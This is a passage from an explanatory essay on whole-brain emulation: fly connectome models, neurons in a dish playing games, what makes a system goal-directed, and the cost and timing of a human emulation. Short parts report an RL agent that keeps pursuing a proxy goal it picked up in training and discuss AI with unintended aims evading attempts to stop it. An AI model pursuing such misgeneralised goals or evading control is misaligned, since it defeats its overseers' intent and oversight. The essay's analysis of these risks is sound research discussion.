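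Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience institute in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon's account of its embodied fly does not include a random-network control either. Other teams have compared real and rewired fly connectomes, and their results depend on what they measured and how they rewired the connectomes.

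A rewired network usually keeps some features of the original, so that it differs only in what the experiment is meant to test. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), on a model of fly vision, describes a common procedure. The software picks two connections, from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, and replaces them with connections from *a* to *d* and from *c* to *b*. After many swaps, each neuron has the same number of inputs and outputs but different partners. If the real network does better than the rewired ones, the choice of partners matters, not just the number of connections.

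Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran this control on a simulated fly body. They trained a network wired like the whole fly brain, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a rewired version, a fully random network and an ordinary artificial neural network. The table shows the average error in the body's angle, in degrees, when the simulated fly walked at three centimetres per second.

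| Network | Straight ahead | Turning at 4 radians per second | Turning at 7 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Fully random network | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |

The real connectome gave the smallest errors and learned fastest, so the fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body. But when the virtual fly moved in a straight line, the rewired and ordinary networks' errors were only about two degrees larger, and a viewer would struggle to tell the networks apart on video. The comparison was also slightly uneven because only the real network had connections of different strengths, though Jin and colleagues report that it still performed best when they removed those differences.

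Training could also hide biological mistakes. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, the same assumption that had caused the 2024 model to get one response wrong, yet their trained network still walked well. Its success is therefore evidence that the wiring is useful, but not that the network works the way a fly's brain does.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, avoided this difficulty by not training any part of their model. They modelled the leg circuits in the nerve cords of two male flies, each with about 10,000 neurons, and fixed the strength of every connection at its synapse count. A neuron's firing rate *r* follows 20 d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + max(0, tanh *u*), where time is in milliseconds and *u* is the neuron's total input. To start the model walking, they stimulated the two DNg100 neurons, which trigger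 forward walking in real flies, and then recorded the activity of the motor neurons.

The team could adjust only three numbers: the overall strength of the connections, the relative strength of inhibition and the size of the drive. They searched the same 132 combinations for the real networks and for each rewired one, so no network had an advantage. They made 30 main rewired networks per fly, in six groups, each preserving more of the original structure than the last.

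Walking requires the muscles that extend a joint to alternate with those that flex it. For each of 20 such pairs, Guan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the activity of the motor neurons controlling the two sets of muscles and reversed its sign. A pair scored zero if either group's activity barely varied. The average over all pairs is positive when opposing muscles alternate and negative when they pull together.

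Many rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones, but none coordinated the muscles as well as they did. In one fly, the real network scored 0.31 for coordination and the best rewired network scored 0.14. In the other, the scores were 0.17 and 0.08. The team traced the difference to an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent through another neuron. Both real networks had this arrangement and no rewired network did. The coordination score fell below zero when the team exchanged inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, but kept at least 81 per cent of its value when they exchanged inputs within each group.

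This supports the reviewers' suspicion about rhythm. Oscillation is so easy to produce that it is weak evidence that a brain model is right, but the timing between opposing muscles does depend on the fly's own wiring. But the model has no body or sensory feedback, and Guan and colleagues have not yet compared its timing with recordings from walking flies. The advantage over some rewired networks also disappeared in earlier simulations that treated glutamate as excitatory.

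The method of rewiring can reverse the result. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved virtual animals that foraged for food, some with a compressed fly connectome for a brain and some with randomised wiring. After 550 generations, the animals with the standard kinds of randomised wiring were ahead. Randomisation had created shortcuts from the smell receptors to the descending neurons, which let the animals react to odours at once. More than 10 per cent of the receptors' output went directly to descending neurons in the randomised networks, compared with 0.012 per cent in the connectome.

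Park then randomised only the interior connections, keeping those from the senses and to the motor outputs fixed, and the average difference in fitness almost vanished. Adding shortcuts to the connectome raised its fitness from 2.37 to 2.93 when the most were added, so the first result reflected the value of shortcuts in that particular world. Park found no sign that the rest of the fly's wiring gave evolution a better start than random wiring, though the compressed connectome might have lost any advantage the full one has.

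Eon could run a decisive test of how much the connectome contributes to its fly's behaviour without any new biology. It could keep the sensory links, controllers and hand-chosen settings, and replace the brain with many rewired versions that preserve the number of connections and the paths in and out. The test should measure whether the fly steers towards food, grooms when dusty and stops to eat, because the controllers guarantee a normal gait. If the rewired flies did as well as the original, the connectome would be contributing little. If they failed, its wiring would matter, but only predictions that hold up in living flies could show that the model works as a real brain does. The 2024 shuffling test already provides some evidence that the wiring matters for feeding.

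### The male fly connectome and the video games

On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners published a map of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map contains about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Gizmodo (2026), and includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons within one animal, instead of stopping at the descending neurons.

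Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed a fly in Minecraft that flew, groomed itself and looked for food. Events in the game stimulated the model, and the model's activity influenced which action the fly took, but Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) notes that such demonstrations also rely on rules designed by people. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, fed each frame of the shooting game Doom to the model's sensory neurons and translated neural activity into game controls. In another developer's version of Super Mario 64, Mario mostly jumped and bumped into walls.

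In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the version for Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others. It made little use of visual input. Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". As with the sphinx, training could account for almost all of these systems' performance.

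Wormuth tried to make the fly learn by stimulating two dopamine-releasing neurons whenever the player took damage. In a living fly, dopamine can change the strength of synapses, but a model with fixed connection strengths can't learn from it unless the programmer adds a rule for changing them. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes a similar attempt with the game Pong, in which the model failed to learn. The developer concluded that a wiring diagram does not automatically work for a task it did not evolve to perform.

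In boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist describes running all 166,700 neurons about one and a half times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card, so computing power was not the obstacle. The model has a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for a body. The machine's motion sensors send signals back to the model's senses of balance and leg position, a connection that the Doom and Mario versions lacked. The simulated neurons are still identical to one another, as in the 2024 model, because the new map, like the old one, shows the wiring but not how each neuron and synapse behaves.

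According to Mineault, getting a complete loop to work through an intact connectome remains a research problem. Flies are also a favourable case, because their brains vary little between individuals and wiring determines much of their behaviour. More depends on learning in the mammalian cortex, so a static map of a mouse's or a person's brain might predict less of their behaviour than a fly's map does of the fly's.

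## What separates a simulated brain from a goal-directed agent

Eon Systems describes foraging, such as its virtual fly's search for banana slices, as "goal-directed". Whether this is accurate matters for arguments about AI, because a system with unintended aims is most dangerous if it can find ways around attempts to stop it. A brain model of any size that only reacts to stimuli would not do this.

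A goal-directed agent is a system that keeps steering towards an outcome when its circumstances change. To test for this, an experimenter names the outcome the system seems to aim at, then adds an obstacle, moves the starting point or changes the system's need, and checks whether the system still reaches the outcome. One success in one setting proves little, since a clockwork toy pointed at a banana would also reach it. Changing the need especially helps to tell a goal from a reflex. An animal that seeks food only when it is short of energy is regulating its energy, whereas one that eats whenever it tastes sugar may only be responding to the taste.

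### Applying the test

A thermostat passes part of the test. It brings the room to the same temperature from a warm or cold start, and it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. But it has only one action, so it cannot find another source of heat if the boiler fails, and its "need" is a setting that a person chooses. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heating switches off and the room goes cold, because the thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, which usually matches that of the room.

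A living fly's needs come from its own body. A hungry fly will drink weak sugar water that a well-fed one ignores. Eon lists hunger, satiety, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience among the conditions that change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus.

Eon's virtual fly should pass a test that changes its starting point, because taste cues guide its steering wherever it begins. It also returns to the food after cleaning itself. This apparent persistence doesn't require the model to remember where it was going, because the food cue is still there. The model fails when the need changes. It has no hunger, so it would start eating just as readily however much it had already eaten.

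An AI agent can pass a test and still have a different goal from the one its behaviour suggested. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a maze game. In the hardest levels, it must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, to open the doors between it and a gem. In levels with no keys or doors, it goes to the gem. But when the researchers removed the barriers and left the keys, the agent still went for the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time, even though its path to the gem was clear. Training had given it a strong tendency to collect keys in order, which nobody could have seen while the doors made the keys necessary.

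### What the frozen fly model lacks

The brain model inside Eon's fly has almost no way to store a need. Its connection strengths never change, and the effect of input on its neurons fades quickly. The equations of Shiu and colleagues' model imply that a single incoming spike has its greatest effect on a neuron's voltage after about nine milliseconds, and that only 1.4 per cent of that peak remains after 100 milliseconds. Activity can last longer only if neurons in a loop keep one another firing.

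In a living animal, hormones and neuromodulators carry information about the body's needs, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. On their scale, a model with a single chemical system, such as dopamine, ranks only one step above a model with none. These chemicals are also hard to measure, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals.

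A modeller could give the virtual fly a crude form of hunger by adding a number that rises with time, falls with each meal and scales the fly's response to sugar. The fly would then eat when "hungry" and stop when "full", so it would pass that part of the test. But the goal would come from the modeller's rule, not from the fly's brain, and every other need would require another rule.

The model also lacks working reward signals. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different features of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, to outside events. Each kind signals to a different part of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations such as which smells predict food. As in Wormuth's version of Doom, making these neurons fire in a model with frozen weights causes no lasting change, so the virtual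 fly cannot learn that a smell it once approached now leads to danger.

### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

Adding plasticity is harder than adding a hunger variable because synapses change in several ways, at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Each neuron's voltage, while synapses stay the same | Reacting to a stimulus |
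| Tenths of a second to seconds | Recent use briefly strengthens or weakens a synapse | Adjusting to a repeated signal |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses become stronger or weaker for longer | Learning from an event |
| Days to weeks | Synapses grow and disappear | Keeping memories and skills |

The fly model covers only the fast dynamics in the top row, which are not a form of plasticity. Neuroscientists understand these dynamics best because they can insert an electrode into a cell, apply a current and measure how the voltage changes. They can study brief changes in a synapse in a similar way, by sending several spikes in quick succession and measuring whether the response grows or shrinks.

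For slower changes, modellers often use a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the receiving neuron fires a time *t* after the sending neuron, the synapse gains strength in proportion to e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, where τ is typically about 20 milliseconds. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse loses strength by a similar formula. The idea is that a connection should grow when it seems to have helped cause a spike. But the rule comes mostly from experiments with regular, artificial patterns of stimulation, and it may not hold for the irregular activity of a behaving animal.

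Changes over hours and weeks are the hardest to measure. A researcher would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain, along with the activity that reaches them. But mapping the synapses destroys the brain, so each brain provides a single snapshot, which shows the result of a lifetime of learning but not the rule that produced it. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they lack the hormones, sleep and experience that shape learning in an animal. Even in the best-studied species, the longest recordings of activity cover at most a hundredth of the animal's life, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

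The slow rules also depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk and move. An emulation with a slightly wrong learning rule might likewise behave normally at first, then drift from the original as its errors accumulated, which a test lasting a few minutes would not detect.

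### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a general account of where an animal's goals come from. His *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its job from scratch. More than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms the steering subsystem, which contains evolved instincts.

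The steering part guides the learning part, mainly by sending it reward signals. In a deliberately simplified example, Byrnes suggests that people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a person's brainstem rewards high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same machine-learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on its reward and data.

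Hunger is an example of how this could produce goals that change with need. When the body is short of nutrients, steering circuits make the animal feel hungry and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The steering part determines what the animal seeks at a given moment, and the learning part finds ways to get it from new places and around new obstacles. Some responses need no learning. For example, a mouse's brainstem seems to have a circuit that makes the mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead, which often means a bird.

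It is less clear how fixed circuits could give rise to a goal such as getting out of debt, since the hypothalamus has no concept of debt. In Asterisk's account, Byrnes answers that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. One of them might start by predicting the response to physical danger. As a person learns more about the world, it could base its predictions on increasingly abstract ideas, until a thought about an unpaid bill sets off some of the same response. Byrnes calls these circuits "Thought Assessors" and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them.

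Some evidence fits the theory. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have stored many specific instructions. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note moves closer to or further from an older tutor's song, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on both a learned memory and the situation. But neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

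If Byrnes is broadly right, modellers who reproduce only the cortex will get a system that can learn but has no drives of its own, so they would have to choose its rewards. Byrnes expects AI developers to do the same if they copy the brain's learning methods, and therefore expects brain-like AI to have motives unlike any person's by default. In support, Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't depend on the usual social instincts, since some sociopaths seem to lack some of them but understand the world and other people well.

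### Neurons that play Pong

Living neurons in a dish have real plasticity but little of a brain's organisation, the reverse of a frozen-weights model. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) used a simulated network inspired by such cultures to control an artificial animal. It describes the absence of "behavioral drives" in cultured neurons as an advantage for experimenters. Any goal has to come from how the experimenters set up the feedback.

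*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, called DishBrain. The researchers grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Each dish held about 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. The chip connected the cells to a one-player version of Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate (4 to 40 per second) indicated the ball's position. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

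When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. The team based this design on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the study. According to the theory, living systems reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their predictions or by acting on the world. If the theory is right, the cultures should learn to avoid misses because the stimulation that follows is unpredictable.

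The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the following 15. In the later period, both mouse and human cultures achieved longer rallies than before and outperformed all three control groups: chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. But the human cultures had started out worse than the chips with no cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

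A further experiment varied the feedback over three days. Cultures that received the usual noise after a miss improved during a session. Cultures that received silence instead, or for which a miss had no consequence, did not improve significantly. Performance did not improve significantly from one day to the next, so there is no sign that the cultures built on what they had learned.

These results are good evidence that feedback changed the cultures' behaviour, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the design. The team used the disorder of the neurons' firing as a rough measure of surprise. Adjusted for the number of spikes, firing was more disordered after silence than after noise, yet the cultures learned less from silence. If avoiding surprise drives the learning, silence should have worked at least as well as noise.

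The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused a public dispute. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 authors and signatories, objected to the claim that the cultures had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan's team had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) replied that the team had meant the word in this technical sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the term in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for the capacity to feel good or bad.

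Defining the word resolves much of the disagreement, since the experiment gives no evidence about whether the cultures felt anything. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. The test can address whether they were goal-directed, and they pass a simple version of it because they coped with balls that started in random directions. But the paddle controls stayed fixed during play, and nobody showed that a trained culture could adapt if the "up" and "down" regions changed places. The cultures also had no needs that the team could vary. Tara Spires-Jones, another neuroscientist, described their behaviour in a comment for the Science Media Centre (2022) as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses", which seems about right.

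### Doom and the balancing pole

Later experiments used harder tasks but also gave conventional software a larger role. In February 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had connected the neurons to a reinforcement-learning program. The program's encoder learned which electrical pulses to send the neurons, and its decoder converted their spikes into moves. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combination did better than the program alone, although the character still died often.

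It is uncertain how much of the learning took place in the neurons. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suggests that the software may have learned to bypass them, and quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it begins to choose the moves itself. But Cole made that remark in the project's notes (*doom-neuron*) about an optional, more complex decoder. The decoder in the video was a simple weighted sum of the spikes.

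Cole reports that the system learned nothing when random spikes or no spikes at all replaced the real ones. This shows that useful information passed through the neurons, but a cable that only carried the signal would give the same result. The score also kept improving after Cole froze the encoder, which is better evidence that the neurons were learning, though it is unclear from the notes whether the decoder was also frozen. If it was not, the decoder could account for the improvement, as the trained network did in the digital sphinx. Replacing the neurons with a fixed artificial network that responds to the pulses would show whether the neurons' plasticity matters.

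In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to keep a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The organoids succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time with randomly chosen training signals and 46 per cent of the time with signals that adapted to their performance, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). But *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Learned to Balance a Pole* (2026) reports that they lost the skill after a rest. The training apparently caused temporary changes, without the slower processes that turn such changes into lasting memory.

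### Small brains and faithful copies

Goal-directed behaviour does not require a large brain. According to Cosmos, the DishBrain team compared the number of neurons in its cultures to that of a bumblebee. A bumblebee can find flowers, remember where they are and return to its nest, while a culture of similar size plays Pong badly. A fruit fly has far fewer neurons than either and still seeks food, mates and places to lay its eggs. Both insects inherit circuits for navigation, appetite and learning, and these circuits matter much more for goal-directed behaviour than the number of neurons.

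A computer that can run a fly-sized model is therefore powerful enough for some form of agency. If modellers added accurate neuromodulation, signals from the body and working plasticity to the fly model, it should begin to pass the parts of the test that it now fails. Nobody has done this, and the missing data may take years to collect, but there is no known reason it could not work.

The argument is stronger for people. People pursue goals because of how their brains and bodies work, so an emulation that reproduced those workings, including the steering circuits and a substitute for the body's signals, would pursue goals too. Someone could object that goal-directed behaviour depends on living tissue itself, but such claims are usually about consciousness. Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate concepts, and the test requires only behaviour. If the brain's details turn out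 to matter at every level, however fine, a faithful emulation may be impossible, but the obstacle would still be a lack of fidelity.

An emulation might not need every kind of plasticity to count as an agent. People with severe amnesia cannot form new long-term memories, but they still get up to make tea when they are thirsty. Slow plasticity lets an agent improve and remember over days, while pursuing a goal for a few minutes mainly requires a current need and a record of what has happened so far.

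That helps explain how AI systems became goal-directed without copying a brain. Asterisk points out that their stored knowledge, like the fly model's connections, is fixed after training. But training has already adjusted millions or billions of connections in ways that helped the system succeed at tasks, much as evolution shaped the fly's. While an AI agent works, it can also keep a temporary record of its instructions, its actions and their results, which lets it change course without changing its weights. Developers can build such a system without knowing how hunger works in a fly, so the passivity of today's brain models is not evidence that dangerous AI agents are far away.

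## How long a human brain emulation would take and what it would cost

Evidence about when the first human brain emulation might arrive comes from engineering projections and expert forecasts. The projections multiply the cost of today's methods by the size of a human brain. Engineers can measure some of the inputs, such as microscope speed, but have to guess others, such as how much detail an emulation needs.

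### Scanning a whole brain

To trace a brain's wiring, a microscope has to show details about 15 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can show finer detail because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than visible light. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes an alternative to cutting all the sections before imaging them. The microscope scans the top of a block of tissue, a blade shaves off that layer, and the microscope scans the next one.

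Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians fill preserved tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The polymer swells and stretches the tissue to about 20 times its original width. Details that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, so a light microscope can distinguish them. Fluorescent labels can also show the receptors and transmitters at each synapse, which are mostly missing from electron microscope images.

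Like electron microscopy, this method destroys the brain, because the preserving chemicals stop all activity in the tissue and the swelling pulls it apart. If a team later realised it should have labelled another kind of receptor, it would need another brain. Scanners that leave a living brain intact are much too coarse, since functional MRI resolves about a tenth of a millimetre at best.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 under the name djbinder, estimates how long it would take to scan a human brain. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> image points if each point is 10 nanometres wide in every direction. The best electron microscopes record 100 to 200 million points per second, so at the higher speed one microscope would need 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 80 years. Twenty microscopes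 could scan the mouse brain in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

A project would need 38,000 electron microscopes running continuously to finish in five years. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $19 billion to $380 billion. djbinder puts the total at around $100 billion.

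Expansion microscopy is currently even slower. The best method with enough resolution took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, which implies about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Another kind of light microscope works 56 times faster, but its images are not sharp enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine this speed with the first method's resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and the equipment would cost about $4 billion. Nobody has built such a system, and engineers may not succeed in doing so.

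The images would also be hard to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain would produce about one exabyte of data (a billion gigabytes) and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128. Even so, storing ten exabytes for a year would cost about $2.4 billion at current cloud prices, according to an appendix to djbinder's essay.

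### Tracing and proofreading the neurons

Until recently, scanning a brain cost less than correcting the software's tracing of its neurons. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Schons writes that correcting these errors takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops a different way of tracing neurons, says a recent study of about 1,500 mouse neurons took years of work and more than a million manual corrections.

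In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The project could take up to 17 years. A breakdown that E11 Bio (2024) adapted from the Wellcome report gives five years for imaging and seven to 15 for proofreading.

PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in 2025, changed this estimate. Its neural network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It scores whether joining two fragments would produce the shape of a real neuron, and rejects implausible joins before a person sees them. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The Wellcome figure would then fall to between about $90 million and $260 million, roughly the cost of imaging.

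Even at PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, proofreading a mouse's brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 years of full-time work. Google Research separately estimates that a 4.4 per cent reduction in errors would save 157 person-years on a mouse's brain, which implies a similar total of nearly 3,600 person-years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would need about nine million person-years, so human connectomes require almost fully automatic proofreading.

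Several groups are trying to achieve that. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proposes training software on the corrections people made in earlier projects. *ConnectomeBench2* collects more than 700,000 such decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A model trained on them matched human accuracy at repairing broken neurons and spotting false joins, though its accuracy can fall on tissue unlike its training data. E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a colour code that software can follow across a gap in the images. Electron microscopy depends on very thin sections, and losing a few can break the trace of a long fibre. According to E11 Bio, nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

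After adjusting for inflation, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. Reducing the total to $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. The past trend is an unreliable guide to human costs because it covers only small neurons. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron without the new automation.

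The largest sample of human brain tissue imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, around a millionth of a brain. It contains some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey.

### Forecasts of the first human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made one of the few forecasts with an explicit method. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough computing power at an affordable price, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The emulation arrives when the slowest of these does:

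*T* = max(*T*<sub>computing</sub>, *T*<sub>scanning</sub>, *T*<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

For each of 100,000 simulated futures, the model randomly sampled the level of detail the emulation would need and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. A curve fitted to past computer prices gave the year when that budget would buy enough computing power. Large-scale scanning research began at a random time within 30 years and took about ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience research started at the same time, but its duration varied much more.

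The median date was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. These figures exclude the fifth of futures in which computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of futures without an emulation rose to 51 per cent. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether emulation will ever happen. Sandberg warned that its inputs were largely "the author's own guesses".

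One of those guesses now looks outdated, because computing power was the last ingredient to arrive in 56 per cent of the successful futures, but Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues now regard data as the main obstacle. A budget of a billion dollars also looks small next to the hundreds of billions now going into AI. A larger budget would meet the computing condition sooner, but money for computers would not supply the missing neuroscience.

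In May 2023, 30 researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives no agreed date. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and that a scan of every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple of Oxford University presented a plan for the case in which advanced AI was ten years away. Logan Collins of Washington University proposed expanding the brain and imaging it with a powerful X-ray source, which might take about a year, though Collins thought tracing neurons could require sharper and slower scans.

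These proposals described what a determined effort might achieve, and McIntyre's looks far too optimistic. According to the Wellcome estimate from the same year, proofreading a single mouse brain would cost at least 70 times McIntyre's budget. Three years later, the largest published brain map is still that of a fruit fly.

Neuroscientists as a group expect human brain emulation to take much longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200.

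There are reasons not to rely heavily on the 2125 estimate. The team heard back from only about 7 per cent of the computational neuroscientists and 12 per cent of the memory specialists it contacted. Respondents had to choose from a list of years with no option between 2095 and 2125. The survey also set a high standard, since the emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from that of the original brain. Such an emulation would need the original's memories, and respondents disagreed about how much of a memory survives in a preserved brain. Their median probability that a preserved brain could yield an accurate emulation was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the living brain.

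Schons sets a lower standard and gives an earlier date. If someone first emulates a brain of fewer than a million neurons, which might cost $100 million, he suggests that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. It would probably be a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

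Even the budget assumes considerable progress, since Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at present prices for microscopes and storage. The mouse date will be easier to check, because a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

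| Forecast | Method | Human emulation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Random draws from one expert's assumptions | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 for the middle half |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of neuroscientists | 2125 | 2075 (10% chance) to 2200 (90%) |
| Schons | Judgement from cost trends and expert interviews | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |

Forecasts of AGI are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues discuss forecasts of one to four years, and djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which would be between 2031 and 2036. Emulation could arrive at about the same time only if AGI took the full 20 years and Schons's optimistic date proved right. Far more money might bring emulation sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. djbinder accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry would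 bring the dates forward, but thinks such spending is unlikely before AGI.

The two sets of dates also depend on each other. AI has already cut the cost of proofreading, and AGI could do far more of the work. If AGI arrived in 2035 and took over the research, a forecast of 2064 or 2125 would be of little use, and forecasters would need to estimate how long an emulation would take after AGI.

### If AGI comes first

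djbinder estimates that it would take about six months if everything went well and could easily take more than a year. The shorter figure assumes that experiments succeed the first time and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment.

The research would have to go largely in sequence. A team would first need rules for how each type of neuron responds and changes with experience. It would then have to test those rules by scanning and emulating a mouse before it scanned a person, because a failed human scan would waste a human brain. A cautious team might also emulate monkeys before moving to humans.

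| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
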